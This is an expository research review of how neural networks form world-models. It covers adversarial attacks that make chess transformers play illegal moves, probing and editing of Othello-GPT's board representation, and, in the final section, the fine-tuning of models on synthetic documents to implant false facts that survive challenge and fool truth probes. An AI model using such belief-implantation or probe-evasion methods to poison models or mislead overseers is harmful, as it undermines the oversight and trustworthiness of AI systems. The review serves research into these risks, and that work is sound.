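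The second finding is less informative than it sounds. Over a short time step, the next position is roughly twice the current position, minus the previous one, plus a term proportional to the force. A network given only the current and previous positions has therefore practically computed the force once it gets the next position right. The first finding is more important. The networks given a longer history of positions predicted orbits better, using an accurate geometric description of them. Kepler's ellipses are also a model of planetary motion. This kind of test compares a network with one proposed world-model, and a network that fails may have a different one that serves its original task just as well, although it will still give wrong answers when used to calculate forces.

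### Attacks on chess models

The tests described so far depend on a probability cut-off or a choice of new task. Balogh and Jelasity avoid both by testing only whether a model is sound, meaning that it never produces an illegal continuation. A single counterexample shows that a model is unsound. They looked for counterexamples by having an adversary play legal moves as white against a chess model until the model replied with an illegal move.

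They trained 24 transformers of 86 million parameters each, one for each combination of six datasets and four training objectives. Three datasets contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contained games played by people or chess engines. The first objective was to predict the next token of the game, and the second was to predict all the legal moves with equal probability. The other two each added the task of reporting the board position to one of these. On ordinary test games, every model trained on one of the largest datasets made legal moves at least 99.7% of the time.

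For each model, they started 1,000 games from ten-move openings in its training data, then let each of five opponents take over as white. The strongest opponent used the model's probabilities to choose the move that made an illegal reply most likely. The table gives the percentage of games in which the model broke the rules.

| How white chose its moves | 500,000 random games, next token | 10 million random games, next token | 10 million random games, all legal moves | 16 million human games, next token | The same model after 60 random opening moves |
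|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own favourite | 42 | 17 | 90 | 29 | 35 |
| At random | 95 | 67 | 87 | 11 | 50 |
| The model's least likely | 95 | 52 | 90 | 7 | 37 |
| To cause errors in the decoded board | 89 | 54 | 81 | 6 | 25 |
| To make an illegal reply likely | >99 | 97 | 99 | 39 | 86 |

The model trained on 10 million random games with the next-token objective failed in 17% of games when white's moves followed the model's own predictions, but in 97% under the strongest attack. About half of those failures were false announcements that the game was over, and most of the rest were illegal moves. A user might find a false ending easier to catch than an illegal move.

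More training data made the models more robust under every objective. The effect of the kind of data is harder to interpret. The model trained on 16 million human games looks much sounder than the others in the fourth column, but people choose moves that are good, not just legal, so a model that imitates them tends to steer the game into familiar positions. When Balogh and Jelasity started from 60 random moves (30 for each side) instead of a familiar opening, the strongest attack on this model succeeded in 86% of games.

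The models trained to predict all legal moves score poorly in the table, although they generally lasted longer. Trained on 10 million random games, such a model survived an average of 81 moves under the strongest attack, compared with 52 for the next-token model. Their weakness was in long games. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many of the models suddenly became unreliable beyond that point. The rules of chess don't depend on the move number, so these models must have tied their knowledge of the rules to it. Balogh and Jelasity repeated the experiment with 24 models of a second architecture, LLaMA, and found them even less sound.

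### The decoded board and the illegal move

Balogh and Jelasity also trained a linear probe on each model's last layer to read what was on every square. The probe was right about 96% of the time for the next-token model trained on 10 million random games. When they trained the probe and the model together, the probe was almost perfect. The strongest attack still succeeded in 98% of games, so the model evidently could be made to break the rules even when the board could be read from its last layer.

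They then attacked the probe itself, choosing white's moves to maximise its errors. The probe got much worse, but the attack was not very effective at making the model play illegally. The illegal moves the model did make were usually illegal on the decoded board too. For the next-token model above, only 14% would have been legal there. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that in most of their models the decoded board has no causal role in the choice of move.

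The evidence supports this only for the board as read from the last layer. By then a network may already have used its representation of the board to work out a move, so the probe may be reading a leftover copy. They also compared the directions in which the activations would have to change to improve the probe's reading and to improve the move, and found them almost perpendicular. In 768 dimensions, though, nearly any two random directions are almost perpendicular. They did not intervene on the represented board, which is how other researchers found that Othello-GPT's representation of the board affects its moves.

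### Whether worst-case failure is too strict a standard

One could reply that a chess model doesn't need to be perfect against an opponent who can read its probabilities. *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* (2026) argues that the most robust test of a world-model is its usefulness, measured by training an agent inside the model and seeing how well the agent does in reality. By that standard, the taxi network was excellent in a city without roadworks. Soundness is also all-or-nothing, so it doesn't distinguish a model that breaks the rules once in a billion games from one that breaks them in every game.

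But most of these failures occurred even without a clever adversary. One random turn in a hundred was enough to disrupt the taxi routes, and after 60 random moves the model trained on human games failed half the time against an opponent that also played at random. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *Chess-World-Model*, found a milder version of the same problem in networks trained to report the exact position after every move. Accuracy on human games levelled off at about 18 million parameters, so the larger networks all scored about the same. On random legal games of the same length, some architectures still did better than others at 43 million parameters, the largest size they tested.

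The right standard depends on how the cases are chosen. If new cases resemble the old ones, average performance on ordinary cases is a fair guide, and the results of deliberate attacks overstate the risk. The worst case is more relevant when someone is trying to cause a failure, or when a program searches a learned model for the plan with the best predicted result, since the search will favour plans the model overrates. Usefulness on past tasks gives little protection in either situation, and *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World* concedes that its preferred test offers limited insight into specific failures.

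### Tests on larger models

The networks trained from scratch in these experiments had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and each learned a single closed world. Large language models learn from far more varied data, including books that explain the rules of chess and Newton's law, so the results for small networks might not apply to them.

Early tests on general models nevertheless found similar gaps. In 2024, Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4 logic puzzles about the seating of three people. It solved every puzzle that had a single solution, but it scored only 0.21 on compression. This means that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different verdicts on what could come next. In 2025, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full path of a planet and the force on it at ten points, and asked for the force everywhere else. Most of the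 predictions were poor. But the models were not told that the numbers were forces, so they could have learned Newton's law and still failed to apply it here.

Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on 1,500 chess positions. A third were well known from master games, a third came from ten random moves by each side, and the rest had pieces scattered at random over the board. The prompt gave the full position, so the models did not have to keep track of anything. All three proposed illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. The rules are the same in all the positions, although scattered pieces may create more checks and pins to overlook. The comparison between the companies' models used the lowest reasoning settings, at which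 a model writes out few or no intermediate steps before it answers. More reasoning improved GPT-5's play, but the relative gain from each extra token was smaller in unfamiliar positions.

Reasoning also made a difference in *LLM CHESS* (2025), which listed the legal moves for the models because most could not play consistently without them. Errors in following instructions ended 72% of games for models without reasoning and 24% for reasoning models.

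*World Agent* (September 2026) replaces chess with a simulated world that changes according to written rules, and tests how well eight current models predict those changes. When the models could read the full text of the rules, the best of them scored between 0.56 and 0.72 on F1, which combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of real changes that are predicted. When they saw only the rules' names, all eight scored between 0.03 and 0.15. They were better at predicting which rules would take effect (0.28 to 0.50) than the resulting values. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, since a model can hardly calculate an exact value if the necessary numbers appear only in the missing text. With feedback after every step, the models could keep their account of the current state plausible, but they could not reliably predict the state 48 time units ahead.

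## Reading the state of the world from a network's activations

When a chess model makes an illegal move, we cannot tell from its behaviour alone whether it lost track of the pieces or tracked them but failed to use that information. Researchers therefore examine its activations, usually with probes. They developed much of the method on Othello-GPT, a small network that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to predict legal Othello moves (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022).

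### A probing study, step by step

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs change colour, so one move can change squares all over the board. Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of moves from 20 million random legal games, and the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time. Li, Hopkins and colleagues then removed every game that opened on square C5, about a quarter of all possible games, and retrained the network. The error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain its success.

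A probing study starts with a property that the researcher can compute independently, such as the contents of each square on an Othello board. The researcher runs the network on many games and records the 512 numbers at a chosen layer after each move, along with the true board from an ordinary Othello program. For each square, the researcher then fits three weighted sums of the 512 numbers, one each for black, white and empty, so that the correct sum is largest as often as possible. The whole board requires 192 sums, with 98,304 weights. A probe with so many weights can fit coincidences in its training games, so the researcher measures its accuracy on other games.

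### Controls

A probe can still be accurate on new games for reasons unrelated to anything the network learned. One check is to probe an untrained network, whose weights are random. Its activations are a scrambled copy of the input, and a probe can unscramble part of it. Linear probes on an untrained Othello-GPT identified the contents of squares with up to 73% accuracy. Without this comparison, somebody might have taken that accuracy as evidence that the network had learned a rough version of the board. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applied the same check to Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Probes for the coordinates of places did only slightly better on the trained network than on randomised versions of it.

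A probe can also memorise. For example, a probe trained to label words by part of speech can recognise "walk" and recall that it is usually a verb, even if the activations contain nothing about grammar. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed giving each word a fixed random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between a probe's accuracy on the real and the random labels its "selectivity". In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks that track nested brackets were right every time, while probes trained on shuffled labels scored 24%, no better than a guess based on position in the sequence.

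A researcher who uses shuffled labels as a control for a probe has to decide how to shuffle them. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict success or failure from activations at various positions in a model's written reasoning. Some positions have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well just by recognising the position. The control therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. All 50 real probes beat this control, with an average AUROC gain of 0.28 on one model and 0.26 on another.

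Random labels are an imperfect control. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object that the control favours pure memorisers, unlike the real task, because a word's random label never changes, whereas "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially on an untrained network. That accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can tell words apart from their activations, so low selectivity need not mean that the probe is too powerful.

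Probing the raw input helps avoid crediting the network with information it only passed on. In Othello, discs never leave the board, so a linear function of the list of moves already shows which squares are occupied, and only the discs' colours provide a fair test. For text, the usual baseline is a classifier that uses only which words occur. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires probes for one set of moral distinctions to beat such a classifier by at least ten percentage points.

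Limiting the probe's complexity keeps the researcher from mistaking the probe's computation for the network's, as could have happened with the decoder that tracked objects through stories. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at similar accuracy. But a linear probe can miss a property that the network represents, as happened with Othello-GPT. *Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a linear probe's failure shows only that the property is not linearly readable at that layer.

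### The board inside Othello-GPT

The table gives the lowest percentage of squares that each kind of probe got wrong at any layer.

| Probe and labels | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 26.7 | 23.6 | 20.4 |
| Small neural network; black, white, empty | 25.4 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | – | – | 0.4 |

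In 2022, Li, Hopkins and colleagues concluded from the first two rows that the network represents the board nonlinearly. The nonlinear probe's greater power evidently did not explain all of its advantage over the linear probe, since it barely beat the linear probe on the untrained network.

The last row comes from Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, who changed only the labels. Othello-GPT represents a disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that stays black is "mine" before black's moves and "yours" before white's, so the direction that stands for "black" reverses every turn. No single weighted sum can follow that reversal, but a small neural network can. (Their own untrained baseline is a poor one. It scored about 35%, while always answering "empty" would be right 53%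 of the time.)

Both teams then tested whether the network uses this board. Li, Hopkins and colleagues took a game in progress and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed. If the network relies on the board, its top choices should now be the moves that are legal on the edited board. They counted as errors any illegal moves among those choices and any legal moves missing from them. Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. Nanda and colleagues reached 0.10 by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction at every layer, and 0.02 when they erased a disc. This is much stronger evidence than probe accuracy, because each edit should lead to a specific new set of moves.

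The network does not always work from the complete board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. By then most of the remaining empty squares are likely to be legal moves, so cruder cues may be enough. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, 2023) found that edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. In the last few layers, probes could still read the board almost perfectly, but edits had no effect on the move. The chess boards that Balogh and Jelasity decoded may likewise be readable without affecting the move. The two Othello studies disagree about late games. The edits by Nanda and colleagues still worked there, with 0.11 errors, perhaps because they changed every layer at once.

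### Many local rules

Othello-GPT is now mainly of historical interest, as an early demonstration that a network can form a causal world-model from sequences alone. In 2024, researchers who traced individual neurons argued that it computes the board by combining many local rules. One rule is that if a player has just moved on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule ignores whose discs are on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct its errors. It also applies only to those squares, although the same reasoning would hold anywhere on the board.

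Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a short decision tree to each neuron. The trees described 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer well (R² above 0.7). To test the descriptions, the researchers chose two patterns that could each make a given move legal and switched off the neurons matched to the first. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value 29% of the time when only the first pattern made it legal, and 9% of the time when only the second did. The neurons thus do roughly what the trees describe, but the probability usually did not fall that far, so other mechanisms must contribute.

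A network built like this can represent most boards correctly without containing the general rule for trapping discs. Its accuracy on typical boards is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a board that calls for a local rule it never learned. Training data also matters. Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello-GPT trained on championship games produced mostly invalid games once they replaced a small share of its moves with other legal ones, whereas one trained on random games still produced mostly valid games.

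The most recent studies look for structure that separate linear probes miss. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) rebuilt the 192 directions from one vector for each square, one vector for each possible content of a square, and a rule for combining them. Their probe was 99% accurate with 58% as many weights as the linear probes, and edits based on it worked almost perfectly. An accurate set of linear probes may therefore show only part of how a network organises its world-model.

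Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, looked for the rules of the game in the activations, rather than the state of the board. Their linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and distinguished three kinds of violation: playing on an occupied square, trapping no pieces, and moving out of turn. The researchers also tried to detect violations without labelled examples, using only how far the activation moved from one turn to the next. This distance tended to be shorter after an illegal move. A score based on it had an AUROC of 0.68, or 0.75 with the best of eight methods for re-expressing the activations. As a reliability signal, that is better than guessing but would miss many violations or raise many false alarms. The researchers leave open whether changing the activations in these ways would cause illegal moves.

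### Space and time in language models

Researchers have mostly probed language models for facts they can look up. Gurnee and Tegmark, whose probes found the coordinates of places in Llama-2, also recovered the dates of historical figures and events. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these readings were robust across prompts. But co-occurrence could explain the dates as well as it could the coordinates, since a person whose name often appears near "telegraph" probably didn't live in the Middle Ages.

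In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) used probes and interventions to study how a language model represents situations described in its prompt. They gave Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly. The directions for opposite relations were nearly opposite, and the direction for "above and left" was close to the sum of those for "above" and "left".

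The probing results are weak evidence of a spatial world-model, because the sentence already named the relation the probe had to find. A network that only carried the word "above" forward would pass, and adding the representations of two words could produce the apparent geometry. The geometry also looks neat only after the activations are reduced to the three dimensions in which the relations differ most. At the deepest layer tested, "in front" and "behind" were 6 degrees from being exact opposites after this reduction and 84 degrees before it.

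Tehenan and colleagues also intervened on the model's activations. They added the direction that represents a spatial relation, asked the model where the object was, and counted how often it named that relation.

| Relation added | Success in 100 trials |
|---|---|
| Above | 100 |
| Below | 100 |
| Left | 100 |
| Right | 79 |
| In front | 62 |
| Behind | 5 |

They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it spans several tokens, but that doesn't obviously explain why "behind", a single word, also fails. More seriously, the added direction may simply make the model more likely to output "left", without moving the object in any internal layout. A better test would use a question whose answer follows from the position without naming it. If the book is left of the lamp and an edit puts the cup left of the book, the model should also place the cup left of the lamp. The Othello edits pass this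 kind of test, since changing one disc changes which moves are legal elsewhere on the board.

### Readable but not used

Fitting a probe to labels takes no account of what the later layers do. Suppose two numbers in an activation both record whether a disc is black, and later layers respond only to the second. A probe may score perfectly by relying on the first, but changing that number will not affect the output. The failed edit would not show that the network ignores colour, because the network still uses the second number. For the same reason, erasing one direction and seeing no harm doesn't prove that the network can do without the information. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

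In *Lagged Coupling* (September 2026), Xun studied when in training a readable property starts to affect the output. Xun tested six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, each saved at eight points in training, on four families of simple tasks. Xun fixed the measures and decision rules before collecting the main data. The first measure was the AUROC of a linear probe for the target property. The second was the AUROC of the model's own logit margin, which is the raw score of the right answer minus that of the highest-scoring alternative. For the third, Xun added the probe's direction to the activations and compared the change in the margin with the effects of random directions of the same length.

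The probes reached an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps. The outputs improved much more slowly, with the margin's AUROC in the largest model rising from 0.52 to 0.91 over training. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, adding the probe's direction had no more effect than adding a random one. Four of the five exceptions, all within the first 2,000 steps, pushed the answer the wrong way. The fifth helped, but its effect was gone by the next saved stage. Chance would produce about two exceptions in 48. The property also came to occupy far more of the representation along the probe's direction, 57 times as much in the largest model, with no matching gain in influence.

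According to the study's subtitle, representations become readable "before they become causal", but the edits still had no detectable effect in any model at the end of training, so Xun did not observe the representations becoming causal. Learning may also explain little of the early readability. A probe could read the property almost perfectly after less than 1% of training, so it may have been readable from the input, and the paper reports no untrained-network or raw-input baseline to rule this out.

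The edits may have failed because each changed the activations at only one layer, and not because the model doesn't use the information. Li, Hopkins and colleagues had warned that single-layer edits are unlikely to work in a transformer, because later layers draw in unedited information from earlier positions, so they edited several layers in succession. Stronger edits did not help in Xun's experiment, but a stronger edit doesn't stop later layers from drawing in unedited information. For the two largest models, the noise level was also higher than the biggest effect found anywhere in the study. Still, the results undermine the common assumption that a direction taken from an accurate probe will control the model.

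### Edits that create impossible activations

Successful interventions can mislead too, because an edit can produce activations that no real input produces. Suppose one number in an activation lies between 0 and 5 on every real input, and later layers respond to it only when it exceeds 10. The number may track a property of the world perfectly, but it has no effect on the output for real inputs. If a researcher raises it to 20, the output will change, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the network uses it. Comparing the edit with random edits of the same size would not expose the mistake, because a random edit is spread over many numbers and hardly changes any one of them.

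Keeping edited activations within the range that real inputs produce would prevent this error. Researchers can also copy part of an activation from a different real input, though the copied part and its new surroundings may still never occur together naturally. Editing every layer increases the risk. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) did this in *MetaOthello* to networks that play variants of Othello, and acknowledge that such edits "may over-intervene".

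But avoiding all unfamiliar activations would rule out a useful test. In their 2025 definition of a world-model, Li and colleagues suggest checking whether the world-model's causal role also holds for activations that no input produces. A 2022 experiment on Othello-GPT came close to such a test, because the edited boards included 1,000 that no legal game could reach. The network's errors on these boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06, so it predicted almost exactly the moves that would be legal on them. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be very unlikely to have this result. The more specific the predicted change in the output, the less likely an artefact is to produce it.

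### Agreement between separately trained networks

If different networks independently learned the same representation, the reason might be that they learned about the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks do converge in this way, and called the idea the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that appearances reflect a deeper reality. Chawla and colleagues describe it as the conjecture that diverse training drives networks towards representations with the same geometry. Such convergence would be valuable evidence about domains where nobody can compute the true state.

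*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tests a small-scale version of the claim. It trained seven language models with different architectures on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. The models learned very similar board features, and a method that used no labelled boards matched those features to the real board with up to 99% accuracy. This shows that the original finding wasn't specific to one architecture. But all seven models learned from records of Othello games, so the result doesn't show that networks trained on different evidence would learn similar features.

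Similarity measures need controls, just as probes do. Chawla and colleagues trained a single network on ordinary Othello and on a copy with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions for the two boards seemed unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03 on a scale where 1 means identical. After the rotation that best aligned them, the similarity was 0.98. But the same procedure gave random directions a similarity of 0.68, so a similarity of 0.7 after rotation would be almost no evidence that two sets of directions are related.

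Chawla and colleagues backed up the comparison with interventions. When they fed the network ordinary games and rotated its activations at almost any layer, it predicted the right moves in the scrambled notation. In another experiment, the network learned two games with different rules, and directions from one game's probes could edit the other game's board nearly as well as directions from its own probes. This is good evidence that a network can reuse one representation for related worlds, but it is only indirectly relevant to Huh's hypothesis because both boards were in the same network. The researchers also cite earlier work in which a network aligned several vocabularies for Othello only if the vocabularies shared some tokens, which suggests that alignment depends partly on overlap in the data.

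Shared training data is the main alternative to a shared world as an explanation of why networks converge. Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of text, and good predictors of the same text need to track many of the same distinctions whether or not the text is accurate. Tehenan and colleagues cite an early study showing that the language of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the geography of Middle-earth. Two networks trained on the novel could therefore converge on a map of a place that doesn't exist, and their agreement would reflect only their common source.

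Agreement is stronger evidence when the networks' sources are independent, for example when one learns from text and another from satellite images. Even when all the networks are trained on text, researchers can test whether they agree because they represent the world accurately or because they learned the same errors, by looking at questions on which the text is commonly wrong. Many people assume that Rome is south of New York, though it is slightly further north. If separately trained networks all placed Rome too far south, they would have converged on the shared mistake.

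## How training data shapes what a network treats as true

It is hard to tell whether a network trained on ordinary text has learned facts or common mistakes, because nobody has a full list of its training text or knows how much of it is true. Several research teams have therefore written the training text themselves. They know exactly what it contains and which statements are false, so they can check whether the network's internal signals track the truth or something that usually accompanies it.

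### Why a network would keep track of falsehood

Linear probes can often find a "truth direction" in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones, even though nothing in training labels a statement as true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2025) suggests that this direction arises because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a writer who has just called the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to add that the Earth is flat. A network can better predict what that writer will say next if it represents the first claim as false.

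To test this, Ravfogel and colleagues built a training set of sequences that each contain two statements, such as "The capital of France is Paris. The capital of Japan is Tokyo." The data used arbitrary symbols in place of countries and cities. Both statements are correct in a fixed share ρ of the sequences, and in the rest both cities are drawn at random from the list of cities.

Suppose the list has ten cities and ρ is 0.8. A network that has memorised the capitals is given "The capital of France is Rome" and has to complete "The capital of Japan is". If it ignores the first statement, the best probability it can give Tokyo is 0.82. This is 0.8 for the correct sequences plus a tenth of the remaining 0.2, because a random draw picks the right city one time in ten. But only a random sequence can give Rome as the capital of France, so the real chance of Tokyo is 0.1.

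| What the network takes into account | Share of sequences | Chance of Tokyo | Chance of each other city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the first statement | 100% | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| The first statement is right | 82% | 0.978 | 0.002 |
| The first statement is wrong | 18% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The training penalty for a prediction is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave to what came next. After a wrong first statement, a network that ignores the error has an average penalty of 5.1 bits for the second city, and one that uses it has an average penalty of 3.3. Over all sequences, the average penalties are 1.25 and 0.78 bits. As the list of cities grows, the reduction in penalty approaches −ρ log₂ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ), which is 0.72 bits here and is largest when half the sequences are true. Training therefore rewards a network for working out whether the first statement was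 true, even though the statement is unlabelled.

"True" here means only "usual in the training data". If most training sequences had named Rome as the capital of France, the same training process would have led the network to treat "Rome" as the true answer.

### From memorised facts to a truth direction

One layer is enough to do this, provided it ends with a normalisation step, which rescales every activation to a fixed length. In the simplest version that Ravfogel and colleagues analysed, the network adds the city it has memorised for the input country and subtracts the input city. It also subtracts the input country and adds the country that goes with the input city. The terms cancel for "France, Paris" (Paris − Paris − France + France) but not for "France, Rome" (Paris − Rome − France + Italy).

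The next country, Japan, adds a push towards Tokyo. Suppose every component has size 1 and we ignore the rest of the activation. After a correct statement, only the push towards Tokyo remains, so it still has size 1 after rescaling. After a wrong statement, it is one of five components, and rescaling shrinks it to 1/√5, or 0.45, the same size as the push towards Paris. The network therefore becomes less confident after a false statement, and its rescaled activations for true and false sequences fall on opposite sides of a plane. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that without the normalisation step, no linear probe could separate true from false sequences in this network.

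They then trained a one-layer transformer in full, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99% true sequences. It memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training examples, and then gave the correct attribute a probability near 1 even in false sequences, where that attribute hardly ever came next. A linear probe could distinguish true sequences from false ones only after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million examples. At about the same time, the network's predictions became less confident after a false first statement. This order makes sense because a network can't detect that "Rome" is wrong before it has learned "Paris". Both changes came later when true sequences were more common. They still occurred when 99.9% of the sequences were true, but not when all of them were.

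Ravfogel and colleagues trained transformers with two to nine layers on English sentences, again pairing true statements with true ones and false with false. These networks went through the same phases. Each network learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the result doesn't show whether one direction would work for several types.

Two predictions of the hypothesis also held in Llama-3-8B, which learned from ordinary text. The correct answer was about 4.5 times less likely when two false sentences came before a statement about which language somebody speaks than when two true ones did. Shifting the activations along the line from the average false statement to the average true one tended to make the correct answer more likely again. But language models tend to continue any pattern in their prompt, including a run of false statements, so the first result doesn't require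 a general truth signal.

The evidence that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event certainly happened or certainly did not. Only 2.1% of the events were marked as not having happened, but two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict (0.09% of pairs, against 0.04%). These labels record how the article presents an event, so an accurate report that a merger fell through counts as "false". Denials could therefore produce this pattern even if errors do not cluster.

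### Learning whom to trust

A network could also use cues about who is speaking. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando et al., 2023) proposes that truthful speakers share features such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts, and calls such a cluster of speakers a "persona". A network that represents the persona can apply what it has learned about one truthful speaker to another.

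They tested this on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe given only the activations for a question, before Alpaca began to answer, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score of about 65%. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the questions. The share of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74% when another model graded them, and from 32% to 58% when people did. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered the model-graded share to 10%.

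Part of the gain may come from the model simply learning to answer "no", which Joshi and colleagues note is often correct on TruthfulQA because many of the questions rest on a false assumption. On a second collection of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, but fine-tuning on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

Their other experiment used invented arithmetic, with no differences in style. Each operator had two interpretations, and the researchers picked one at random to be "true". For example, an operator applied to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true interpretation and 1 under the false one. They trained small transformers on equations that each began with the name of a speaker. In one version, some speakers used the true interpretation of nearly every operator and others used it for hardly any. A network trained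 on this data predicted that a speaker who had been truthful about three operators would also be truthful about a fourth. When every speaker was truthful about a different mix of operators, the networks made no such consistent prediction.

Since the researchers chose the true interpretations at random, the network can't have identified them as true. It learned which speakers agree with each other, and it would have learned the same grouping if the labels "true" and "false" had been swapped. Using probes, the researchers could read both the true and the false answer from its activations, whoever the speaker was, so it seems to have computed both and then selected the one that matched the speaker.

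In these experiments the cues affect what a network predicts. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, found that cues can also affect how much a network learns from new text. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B on definitions, such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", and on questions and answers about xyz. Each definition began with one of two random strings, which worked like the name of a source. Definitions from one source always matched the answers, while those from the other never did.

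In a second stage, the model read new definitions from both sources, with no questions. It then answered questions about the new aliases better when the reliable source had defined them. Treating the sources differently brought no advantage in the second stage, so the first stage must have changed how the model learned from each. After the first stage, the weight update for a definition from the reliable source aligned more closely with the updates for the matching questions, so learning the definition also helped with the questions. This is a possible mechanism, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues consider it only a partial explanation.

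The effect was small and noticeable only in models with about a billion parameters or more. One result fits poorly with the idea of learned trust. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind an alias, the model did better with definitions from a source it had never seen than with those from the reliable source. In a variant where the sources kept to their usual behaviour 95% of the time, a source's general record outweighed the evidence about a particular claim. The model absorbed the reliable source's occasional wrong definitions more than the unreliable source's occasional right ones, although the answers in the training data contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones.

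### Implanting a false fact

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tried to overwrite facts that a capable model had already learned. Their main method, synthetic document fine-tuning, started with a multi-paragraph description of a world where a false claim is true, for example that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A language model turned the description into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on these documents and an equal number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried putting the false claim in the prompt, and editing the weights directly to replace one association with another.

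"Belief" here means something measurable: a model believes an implanted claim to the extent that it applies the claim in related tasks, maintains it under challenge, and represents it internally like a true one. In the first test, for generality, the model wrote code for a smart oven, explained safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Both the documents and the prompt led it to use 450°F in such tasks, while the weight edits mostly failed to do so.

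Only models trained on the documents usually kept the false claims when challenged. Prompted models often gave them up. The researchers told each model that somebody had just fine-tuned it on something false and that it should answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a passage that assumed the claim, and had a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, did not become consistently less likely to endorse the implanted claims when it reasoned for longer, up to 1,200 tokens. In one case its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still answered 450°F.

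The results depended on how plausible the claim was.

| Kind of false claim | Example | Under challenge | Could a purpose-built linear probe detect this kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually survived | No |
| Event the training data covers | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Usually survived | In 2 of 5 cases |
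| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Usually survived | Yes |
| Egregious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Yes |

The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when the researchers asked it to critique a passage that stated the law. A model's answers to one kind of question are therefore poor evidence of how consistently it treats a claim as true.

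The probes in the last column came from a demanding test in which Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, then looked for any linear direction that separated the false claims from true statements on topics the probe had not seen. An ordinary truth probe, trained on general knowledge, did much worse. Except for the most egregious claims, it usually classified the implanted falsehood as true and the fact that the falsehood had replaced as false. Anyone using that probe to check the model's answers would therefore have accepted false ones, such as the advice to bake a cake at 450°F.

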